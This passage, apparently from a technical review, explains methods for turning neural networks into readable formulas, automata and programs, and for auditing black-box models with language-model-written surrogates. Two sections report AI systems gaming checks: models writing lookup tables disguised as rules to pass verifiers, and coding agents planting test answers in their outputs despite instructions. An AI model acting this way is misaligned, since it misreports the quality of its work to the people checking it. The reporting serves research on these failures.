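e_i = Σ_j (C4 + M_j) / (C5 + (C6 · distance from i to j)^C7)
```

*M* is a halo's mass, and the *C*s are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

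They also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and recovered a formula of the same form.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Like NeuroRule's rules for extreme patients, the formula is more accurate than the original network on unfamiliar cases, so it works better as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it. Cranmer and colleagues also refitted the constants to the true data after extracting the formula, so the final version is only partly a copy of the network.

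### State machines from queries and counterexamples

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted finite-state machines from such networks. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state comes next, and its final state determines whether it accepts or rejects the sequence. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

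Their method uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a machine by asking two kinds of question. One asks whether a given string should be accepted, which the network can answer directly. The other asks whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, for a string that it gets wrong. Nobody can check every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to look for mistakes:

1. L\* proposes the smallest machine that fits the answers so far.
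2. The program divides the network's possible hidden states into a few regions and treats each region as one state of a second machine.
3. It explores the two machines side by side until they conflict, then runs the network on the strings involved.
4. If the proposed machine was wrong about a string, L\* uses that string to improve it. If the second machine was wrong, the program splits the region responsible.
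5. The process repeats until the machines agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network has classified it. However, the two machines may agree with each other without matching the network.

The method recovered the correct machine for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. On networks trained on random languages that require ten-state machines, the extracted machines matched the networks on at least 99.8 percent of strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the hidden states into a fixed grid, often produced machines with more than 60,000 states.

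The search also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings as balanced or unbalanced parentheses. Most counterexamples let L\* handle one more level of nesting, but one was an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The method found within seconds that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

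But Weiss and colleagues could not extract a usable machine from the email network. The last complete proposal had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspect the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine. So the method can show that a network is wrong even when it cannot describe what the network does.

### How MIPS turns a network into Python

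A finite-state machine lists states and the transitions between them, but not what the states represent. A four-state machine for binary addition is much easier to follow once the reader knows that its states represent two bits, one of which is the carry. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that looks for such meanings automatically and writes the result as Python code.

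MIPS starts by finding the smallest recurrent network that can do the task. The network has the form

```
h_new = f(h_old, x)
y     = g(h_new)
```

Here *x* is the next input, *h* the hidden state and *y* the output, while *f* and *g* are small neural networks. Five numbers describe a design: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each network. MIPS ranks about 75 million designs from simplest to most complex, then tries designs at increasing intervals up the ranking, training five networks for each. When one of the five answers all 65,536 test cases in a batch correctly, MIPS uses binary search to look for a simpler design that also works.

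The size of the smallest network that works can be informative. To output the number from *k* steps earlier, the network needed a hidden state of *k* + 1 numbers, exactly enough to store the current number and the *k* before it.

The weights of even a minimal network look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix *A* and adjusting the other weights to compensate leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the update is *h_new* = *W*·*h_old* + *V*·*x*, the adjustment replaces *W* with *AWA*⁻¹ and *V* with *AV*. MIPS chooses *A* so that *W* is in Jordan normal form, meaning that each number in the hidden state depends on itself and at most one other (or is sometimes paired with another in a rotation). Further steps simplify the input weights, remove unnecessary constants, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

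For a network that adds the last five numbers, skipping these steps gives a program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, the update becomes

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
```

The program then replaces the old values with the new ones and outputs their sum. A reader can see that it stores the last five numbers and shifts each one place at every step.

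### From hidden states to bits and integers

The next step replaces the network's decimal values with exact bits or integers. Suppose a hidden state consists of one number, which takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. MIPS compares the gaps between them:

```
gaps:                     1.5, 4.5, 6.0, 3.0, 4.5, 1.5
largest common divisor:   1.5
values:                   1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2
```

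The program can now store 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead. The integer 3 would correspond to 4.7, which never occurred in the data, but the method does not need every integer to appear. Because real hidden states are noisy, MIPS treats a small enough remainder as zero when finding the divisor.

If the hidden state encodes two integers, the points form a slanted grid with some points missing. MIPS finds the grid's smallest cell by applying the same idea to areas instead of gaps. When the update is linear, MIPS can get the grid's directions from the weights.

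When a network stores bits, its hidden states form clusters. In the network for binary addition, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough to encode two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labeling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the labeling that gives the shortest program. The two bits were the output and the carry. Three bits would allow 40,320 labelings and four bits about 21 trillion, so trying them all is practical only for very small memories.

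MIPS now has a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of current state and input. It looks for a short formula that reproduces the table. For bits, it compares several Boolean formulas. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then searches all expressions of up to six symbols. It inserts the formulas into a template with a loop. This is the program for binary addition:

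```
def f(s, t):
    a = 0; b = 0
    ys = []
    for i in range(10):
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]
        next_a = b ^ c ^ d
        next_b = b+c+d > 1
        a = next_a; b = next_b
        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", so `b ^ c ^ d` is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The variable `b` is the carry. The table follows the program as it adds 3 and 1, starting with the lowest digit.

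| Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output digits are 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. MIPS rediscovered the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the addition taught at school. Michaud and colleagues later proved that the program works for any binary numbers.

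### What MIPS solved and why it failed

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo example lists and asked it to write the code, with three attempts per task, and it solved 30. Both solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

| Formula that MIPS searched for | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
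|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on integers | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Other integer formulas | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| None suitable | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of the tasks MIPS solved were linear, such as adding or repeating recent numbers. It failed on some tasks that a programmer could code in one line, including finding the largest number so far.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure, the first of which is noise. For the task "absolute value of the current number minus absolute value of the previous one", the hidden states almost formed a grid, but MIPS assigned a few points the wrong integers. A person could still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS requires an exact match, so it found no formula.

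Second, some of the networks that output the most frequent number so far store information as continuous quantities. There is no grid to find, so the later conversion into exact integers cannot work, however accurate the network is.

The benchmark also left out every task that the recurrent network could not learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure how often MIPS can translate a network that already works, rather than how often it can go from examples to code. The translated networks all had hidden states of seven numbers or fewer, although the largest network in the benchmark needed 81.

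Some correct programs were hard to read. One program returns the current number by computing `a = 99 - x` and then outputting `99 - a`, because the network had counted backwards from an arbitrary starting point. The program for "bitwise and" keeps two bits of memory and updates one of them with a six-clause formula, although the task is just `c and d`.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo dates from January 2024, when it was OpenAI's newest model, and is a poor guide to what language models can do now. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (November 2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 harder tasks, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. The model had to write each solution directly as the weights of a neural network, without training. On 13 tasks of this kind, every run produced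 a network with 100 percent accuracy on new examples.

Michaud and colleagues warned that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model. But MIPS is more useful for finding out how a particular trained network works, because a language model that solves the same task from examples may use a different algorithm from the network.

### Networks designed to become code

Translating a network into code is easier if the network's design already resembles a program. In *Automated discovery of algorithms from data* (2024), Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin describe deep distilling, a method that trains a network with symbolic structure and then condenses its weights into short code that can include loops. The code is equivalent to the network and can handle much larger problems than those in the training data.

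Similar work on transformers builds on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns readable RASP programs into transformer weights. Because the correct program is known, researchers can use the resulting networks to test methods for interpreting weights.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead trains a restricted transformer that a discrete program can describe completely. An ordinary transformer adds the results of all its parts into one shared list of numbers, where they overlap. The restricted version gives each variable its own section of the list, so a reader can tell which variables each part reads and writes (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024).

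*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to numerical formulas with the Discrete Transformer. Each of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, must copy a single value from one position. Each arithmetic unit normally combines only two values. Training begins with soft choices about which values to use and sharpens them by lowering a temperature from 10 to 0.1. Afterwards, a program tests whether each attention head always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each arithmetic unit.

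One of their networks checks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With the names shortened and identical terms combined, the extracted program is

```
v      = (prev − 0.41) · (cur − 0.41) · 3.57 − 0.61
output = −0.56·v + 0.17·cur + 0.17·prev
```

Few people could recognize the task from these lines. Multiplying them out gives about 0.99·cur + 0.99·prev − 2.00·cur·prev + 0.01, and rounding gives cur + prev − 2·cur·prev. This equals 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Much of the readability therefore comes from the algebra done after extraction.

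Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, leaving out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of the 24, compared with 21 for MIPS. The method also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. But its design restricts what the network can compute, and combining information from a whole sequence may require more layers as the sequence gets longer.

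Zhang and colleagues also changed which algorithm the network learned. The network normally used arithmetic to find the larger of two numbers, but when they removed the arithmetic units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

These designs do not help with transformers already trained in the usual way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers of the GPT-2 type. They first rewrite the network as a program in their own version of RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values.

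The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer network and a four-layer network to find the most frequent character in a string. The translation of the first had 56 lines, and the translation of the second had 16,201,616. They then removed every part that had little effect on the answers and replaced the remaining tables of weights with simple operations where possible. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the most frequent.

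The program below comes from a network that reads brackets nested up to four deep and predicts which symbols may come next.

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers among the symbols so far. There is exactly one start marker, so comparing the other shares with its share gives the counts. The second line allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if the counts match. The last two lines turn these results into predictions.

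The second line of this four-line program is less readable than it looks, because `element_wise_op` stands for a learned black-box function that no simple operation could replace. Huang and colleagues worked out what it does by giving it sample inputs.

The networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 150. Decompilation worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where a network learned to handle the longer strings. It failed on the three algorithmic tasks and three languages where no network did. A program counted as successful if it matched the network on at least 90 percent of inputs, so even a successful program may differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

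Huang and colleagues consider the failures informative, since a network that cannot handle longer strings has probably not learned a simple algorithm. This is a reasonable conclusion about how transformers learn, but it is less welcome to an auditor because the networks that most need inspection may be the hardest to translate, as with the email network that Weiss and colleagues studied.

The largest of these transformers had four layers of width 256, or roughly 3 million weights outside the input and output tables. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, which has learned grammar and facts about the world as well as algorithms. They think shorter programs for individual tasks may exist inside such a model.

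### Programs for parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with much larger models by copying only their attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier word a weight that sets how much information it takes from that word. Hayes and colleagues recorded these weights while the models processed simple children's stories, then had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that predict the weights from the text. Covering all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

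They measured fidelity by overlap, dividing the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, while the program puts everything on the first. The overlap is

```
(min(0.8, 1) + min(0.2, 0)) / (max(0.8, 1) + max(0.2, 0)) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67
```

Average overlap was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. If the weights for each word add up to 1, the programs put roughly 18, 15 and 12 percent of the attention on the wrong words.

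These averages use the best program for each head from the whole collection, which was usually not the program written for that head. In TinyLlama, 99.9 percent of heads were matched better by a program written for another head, and using the better match raised the average overlap by 39 percentage points. Many heads in GPT-2 mostly attend to the first word, so one general program can fit many of them without capturing how they differ.

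Hayes and colleagues also replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 percent on average. Because many attention heads do very little, they also tried deleting the same heads for comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, programs and deletion had almost the same effect in GPT-2 until about half the heads were replaced or deleted. The early replacements therefore provide little evidence that the programs capture anything important.

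The programs also determine only which positions a head attends to. The original network still computes what information to take from those positions and how to use it, so a reader of the code understands only a small part of the computation.

### Writing and reading weights with language models

Mehta and colleagues have Claude Opus 5.5 choose every weight in a network for a stated reason, so they don't need to extract the algorithm afterwards. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the network repeatedly replaces them with their difference and the smaller of the two, a method known since antiquity. Three units carry out each step, and the network repeats the step 1,000 times. For the 13 algorithmic tasks, the smallest networks that performed perfectly had a median of 166 parameters.

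Mehta and colleagues tested whether people could understand the networks by using another language model as a stand-in for human readers. One session of Claude described each network in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt it from that description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were perfectly accurate. Language tasks were harder, and the networks for them stayed near 190,000 parameters. The best network for judging whether a review is positive relied on 1,515 handwritten word patterns. The networks for recognizing paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

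If the goal is only a readable solution, ordinary code may still be the better choice. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models wrote both networks and programs for playing a game, and every model's programs scored higher than its networks. One of the networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights.

A language model that could read weights might be able to explain networks trained in the usual way. *Weight Oracles* (2026) tested a basic requirement for this by training a language model to calculate the outputs of small transformers, each with one layer and a width of 8, from their weights. The model reached 99.0 percent accuracy on transformers it had not seen, but only after the researchers split the calculation into five steps and left the nonlinear operations to ordinary code.

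## Language models that write the surrogate

A language model can write a surrogate from a black box's inputs and outputs, without reading its weights. It writes a program meant to reproduce the outputs, then revises the program if some don't match. It can write any kind of program, whereas MIPS searches a fixed set of formulas and a tree-growing algorithm can only build trees. It can also use what it has learned about lending, medicine or software, which helps if the black box follows the conventions of its field but hurts otherwise.

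### The write-run-revise loop

```
examples = [(x, teacher(x)) for x in first_inputs]
for attempt in range(max_attempts):
    program = language_model.write(examples)
    mismatches = [(x, teacher(x)) for x in new_inputs() if program(x) != teacher(x)]
    if not mismatches:
        break
    examples += mismatches
```

Suppose a language model is given the six loan applicants and writes the rule "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 25". In a test on new applicants, the black box refuses one with an income of 42 and a debt of 20, whom the rule would approve. The language model could lower the debt limit to 15, or it could guess that the limit is 40 percent of income. Both revisions fit all seven applicants. Testing the black box on an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 30 would distinguish between them, because only the second revision would approve that applicant.

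Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, tested 18 language models on this loop, using 1,114 hidden Python functions as black boxes. Each model started with ten examples and could receive up to thirty. It could also make two calls to a tool that looks for inputs on which its program and the hidden function differ. In one case, the hidden function checked whether a list contained duplicates. The model's first program compared the items in pairs and matched every example. The tool then found a list on which the hidden function raised an error and the model's program did not. The model inferred from the error message that the hidden function put the items in a set, and its second program was correct.

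The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 52.7 percent of the functions. Allowing more submissions to the testing tool raised the success rate. But every black box in this benchmark is itself a short program, so a short program can always reproduce it exactly, which may not be true of a neural network.

### Inputs that nobody tested

Wei and colleagues found that 67.6 percent of o3-mini's first attempts fitted all ten starting examples, but only 38.9 percent passed the testing tool. So more than two fifths of the programs that fitted the starting examples were wrong on other inputs.

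*Trace2ST* (2026) recovers the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 recovered programs, 43 matched their recording exactly, and average agreement on other recordings was 0.94. In an earlier trial, one program matched its recording exactly but scored only 0.70 on new ones. The language model had assumed that the controller's timer ran for one second, when the true value was 1.5. The recording showed only that the timer ran for at least a certain time, so the model could not have determined the true value from it.

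*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) draws the same conclusion about agents that write programs to imitate a game. A program that replays every recorded move correctly may still be wrong about states the agent never reached.

Choosing inputs well reduces the problem. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have a language model write many candidate programs, group the ones that behave alike on a sample of inputs, and query the black box where the answer should narrow down the groups most. An answer is certain to provide at least

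```
information in bits = −log2(probability of the most likely answer)
```

The five surrogates of the loan model, one in each form, all fitted the first six applicants. If they are equally likely, querying the loan model about applicant A again provides no information, because all five predict "approve". For the applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 20, three surrogates predict one decision and two predict the other, so the loan model's answer provides at least −log2(0.6), or 0.74 bits.

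The search stops when one group holds more than half of the probability. If the correct group starts with probability *p* and every answer provides at least *γ* bits, the number of queries is at most

```
log2(1 / 2p) / γ  +  1
```

With *p* at one in a thousand and *γ* at 0.7, that is 13 queries. On the CodeARC functions, this method raised the accuracy of five small open models by up to 22 percentage points but lowered the accuracy of a sixth, Ministral-8B. The highest accuracy was still only 41.5 percent.

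### Lookup tables posing as rules

A program can also fit every example without containing a rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates the two groups. A proper answer would be, for example, that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. One answer from GPT-5 put such a list in the form of a rule, under which a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or one of several other named cars.

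To detect this, the researchers renamed every train and car and ran the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of names fails. They found no lists from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, but many from GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checking. GPT-5-mini produced no lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In a training experiment, a model learned to write lists when the checker tested only the given examples, but not when the checker also renamed the objects.

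A surrogate that lists its training inputs would have perfect fidelity on them and fail on new ones, so the loop's fresh inputs should expose it. But the loop can also build such a list gradually, because the language model can fix each returned mismatch by adding a special case. Once a mismatch goes back for revision, that input is no longer held out, so measuring the final program's fidelity requires another set of inputs that never enters the loop.

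### Code that reflects the writer's expectations

When examples leave several programs possible, the language model tends to write the one it assigns the highest probability. In CodeARC, revealing the hidden function's name, such as `is_palindrome`, raised o3-mini's success rate from 52.7 to 59.5 percent. The names helped because they described the functions accurately.

Expectations can also stop the search too early. Chan and Cotterell found that, for all six models, the most probable group of programs was correct far less often than its probability implied. Their method fails when a wrong program starts out more plausible than the right one and no query rules it out. This is a particular problem for auditors, who need to find strange rules. If a lender's model has a strange rule, a sensible rule that fits the same examples will seem more plausible.

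*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) gives a language model a reference program for a grid puzzle and asks for small edits that would reproduce a wrong answer from a person or a machine. On grids of ten or more cells, the edited program's output may differ from that answer in at most two cells. But one wrong answer is little evidence of how the person or machine reasoned, and different edits may produce it for different reasons.

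### Training a model to write copies

In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student report from a Stanford course, Tey and Jiang trained small language models with reinforcement learning, using agreement with the black box as the reward. The black boxes in the main tests were 11 short programs, such as one that decides the outcome of rock-paper-scissors.

| | Before training | After training |
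|---|---|---|
| Examples supplied | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Model chooses its own inputs | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Each figure is the average share of test cases matched. The rows used different models, of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the gap between them is not due only to the difficulty of choosing inputs. The results are also optimistic because they use the best training step or the best turn for each program. On the hardest program, which converted marks to letter grades, the models usually found the right structure but the wrong thresholds, for instance putting the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93.

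Tey and Jiang then copied a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had asked whether to buy various houses. This program matched 87 percent of its answers:

```
buy = cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2
```

The distance is to the nearest school, so the program rejects houses very close to one. That could be a quirk of Gemini or an accident of the sample. The 87 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini answered "no", since a program that always answers "no" might score nearly as well. In a second task, the model had to choose a favorite from two numbers. The program for this task returned the second number and matched 72 percent of the answers, compared with half for guessing.

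### A blinded test on clinical models

The strongest test so far is *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death, or death or dependency, within six months. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted error. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

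GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were flawed. In each audit, it could run code and query the model but not look inside it, and it then had to write a surrogate as a sum of straight lines, bends and products of two inputs. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary additive surrogate with 42 terms. The table shows, for each kind of model, how much of the variation in output the surrogates reproduced on later patients.

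| Audited model | GPT-6 Astra's surrogate | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had higher fidelity but were longer, with a median of 128 terms. The simple surrogate was already close, so the clinical models must have been nearly additive, and a black box with stronger interactions would be a harder test. Access to the weights of the two unaltered neural networks hardly helped, raising fidelity for them from 0.947 to 0.951.

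GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. The three misses were all on the smallest reversal, which it missed in every run. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also listed the three kinds, so the study does not show whether it would notice a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

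The audits also contained many false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of these were real but tiny steps in the tree-based models, and the median step changed the odds of the outcome by about 16 percent. For another 15 percent of the reports, the checks found no trace of the problem. The audits reported more problems in unaltered models than in flawed ones, at 17.3 per run against 10.0. Users of such audits should therefore have a program check each claim against the model, which only requires more queries.

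The surrogates were also a poor source of medical knowledge, since a faithful copy includes the noise that the teacher model learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models, and only 11 percent of them held in later patients.

### Inventing models that a machine can read

*Agentic-imodels* gives the language model the broader task of inventing new kinds of model. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, writes each model as a Python class that can fit data, make predictions and print itself as text. The agent aims for accurate predictions and printed text that another language model can follow. It edits the class, sees a score for each aim, and tries another idea. Nine such runs produced 467 models.

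The prediction score comes from 65 tables of real or simulated data. The program ranks every model by its error on each table and averages the ranks, scaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

The other score measures simulatability with a machine in place of the human reader. For each test, the class fits artificial data from a known formula, such as *y* = 3*x*₀ + 2*x*₁ plus noise. GPT-4o then sees only the printed model and answers a question about it. A linear model might print

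```
y = 2.98*x0 + 1.97*x1 + 0.03*x2 + 0.01
```

One question is what the model predicts when *x*₀ = 2 and the other inputs are zero, and the answer is 5.97. Others are about which inputs matter, how changing one would affect the output, or what input would produce a given output. The agent saw its results on 43 of the 200 tests during the search, and the other 157 were held out.

| Model | Prediction rank | Held-out tests passed | What it prints |
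|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.17 | a summary of a large neural network |
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 0.71 | one linear equation |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 0.80 | a short formula |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 0.78 | slopes and short tables |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | a tree with four leaves |

HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN and passes four times as many tests. This result is less impressive than it looks because HingeEBM, mentioned earlier, prints a single slope of 1.54 but also uses a hidden EBM to predict. It first fits a set of bent lines and adds the EBM only when the remaining errors are large enough. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", a method HingeEBM does not use.

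In that example, the true slope for the input *x*₂ is 1.5 when *x*₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. With *x*₂ at −2 and the other inputs at zero, the true formula gives −0.6, but the printed equation gives −3.19. The hidden part captures the change in slope, so someone relying on the printed equation would badly misjudge the model's prediction.

Ordinary linear regression, which also prints a linear equation, passes 69% of the held-out tests, almost the same as HingeEBM. Many of the tests use linear data, for which the printed equation and the full model are nearly the same. On the real tables, the hidden part can improve the predictions without affecting the readability score, so the two scores do not show that HingeEBM is both accurate and readable on the same data. Eight of the ten models that the paper highlights separate what they print from what they compute in some way. The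 four-leaf tree does not, but it predicts much less well.

Most of these models learn from the data rather than from a teacher, so they are not strictly surrogates. Among the few that do use teachers, DistilledTreeBlendAtlas trains a linear student to imitate forests and boosted trees. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which has the highest readability score in the table, prints a student's formula but uses boosted trees to predict whole data sets. The formula therefore describes those predictions only as far as it matches the trees, and neither score measures that match.

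Some agents also cheated by writing answers to the 43 development tests into their models' printed text, despite an instruction not to. This happened most often in the run with Codex at its highest effort setting. The researchers noticed because those models scored much worse on the held-out tests.

### Readable to a machine, or to a person?

The readability score depends partly on which language model grades it. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o as the grader, HingeEBM's score fell to 50 percent and TabPFN's to about zero. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the printed text lacked the information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The two graders still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

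The printouts were useful to other language models. Four data-analysis agents answered research questions about 13 data sets, with and without a package containing ten of the invented models. GPT-4o rated their analyses 8 to 73 percent higher with the package, and the weakest agents gained the most. Pointing the agents to existing packages of readable models made little difference.

None of these tests used human readers, and *Agentic-imodels* leaves that to future studies. People's results may differ from a language model's. Unlike most people, a language model can multiply a dozen decimals without a calculator, though not always correctly. But people can take in a plotted curve at a glance, as Tan and colleagues found with bicycle rentals, and these tests allow only text. A standard EBM passed just 49 percent of them, although its curves make it one of the easier models for a person to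 interpret. The score could still serve as a quick first filter, because a model that prints too little information for a language model to predict its output also prints too little for a person.

### Surrogates of language models

A language model can also be the teacher. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients, described each in a sentence, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a medical estimate. They then fitted a linear formula to the answers.

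One experiment used surrogates to measure how much of a race correction for kidney function remained in the language models. The correction comes from a 2009 equation for estimating how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, which raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9 percent. Medical societies have since abandoned the correction as unfounded.

| Source | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
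| 2009 equation | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

If GPT-4 estimated a White patient's kidney filtration rate at 80, it would typically estimate about 92 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test. Such overestimates can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but the method needs only queries and would work on any of them.

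A second experiment, on heart disease, used 20 risk factors. The surrogate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the waist-to-hip ratio 9.3 times as much weight as GPT-4's did, while Gemini's gave it a slightly negative weight that could be due to chance. Han and colleagues tested the surrogates on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and all three ranked people by risk slightly better than two standard clinical formulas.

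That test, however, measures accuracy rather than fidelity. The language models' answers clustered around certain values, while the surrogates' were spread smoothly. Han and colleagues count the smoothness as an advantage, along with speed, since the formulas run at least 900 times faster than the language models. Both are good reasons to replace the language model with the formula, but as an explanation of the model, the formula leaves out the clustering. Like any additive surrogate, it could also miss a bias that affects only some patients. The researchers warn that finding no bias this way does not prove there is none.

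Querying an expensive language model thousands of times can cost too much. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) query a cheaper language model instead and use its answers to explain the expensive one. Their explanations reached over 90 percent fidelity at 9.5 percent of the cost. Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest caution, because two language models can agree on answers while relying on different parts of the text. Liu and colleagues therefore first run a statistical check that the two models behave alike around the inputs being explained. The cheaper model saves money, but it is still a black box and does not itself make anything readable.

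### Writing the code once

If a short program can do a language model's job, there may be no need to keep calling the model. In *Metadata-Driven AI*, Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot (2026) have a language model write a program for each analysis, then store the program and run it without the model. The model is given a description of the columns but never the data. As with distillation into code, the result is a readable program in place of a black box, but this is not distillation because the program does not imitate a set of answers.

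Their example is a table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife. A user asks which five species caused the most damage. The language model receives a four-kilobyte description of the table and returns a program that works like this Python version:

```
totals = {}
for row in rows:
    species = row["Wildlife Species"]
    cost = parse_number(row["Cost Total $"]) or 0
    totals[species] = totals.get(species, 0) + cost
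top_five = sorted(totals, key=totals.get, reverse=True)[:5]
```

Canada geese come first, at $15.4 million. A reader can see that the program counts a missing cost as zero and decide whether that is acceptable. The program also gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model reading the table might not.

Reuse also saves money. Pawlak and colleagues cite a similar system, Compiled AI, which after about 17 runs became cheaper than calling a language model for every case. After a thousand runs, it had used 57 times fewer tokens.

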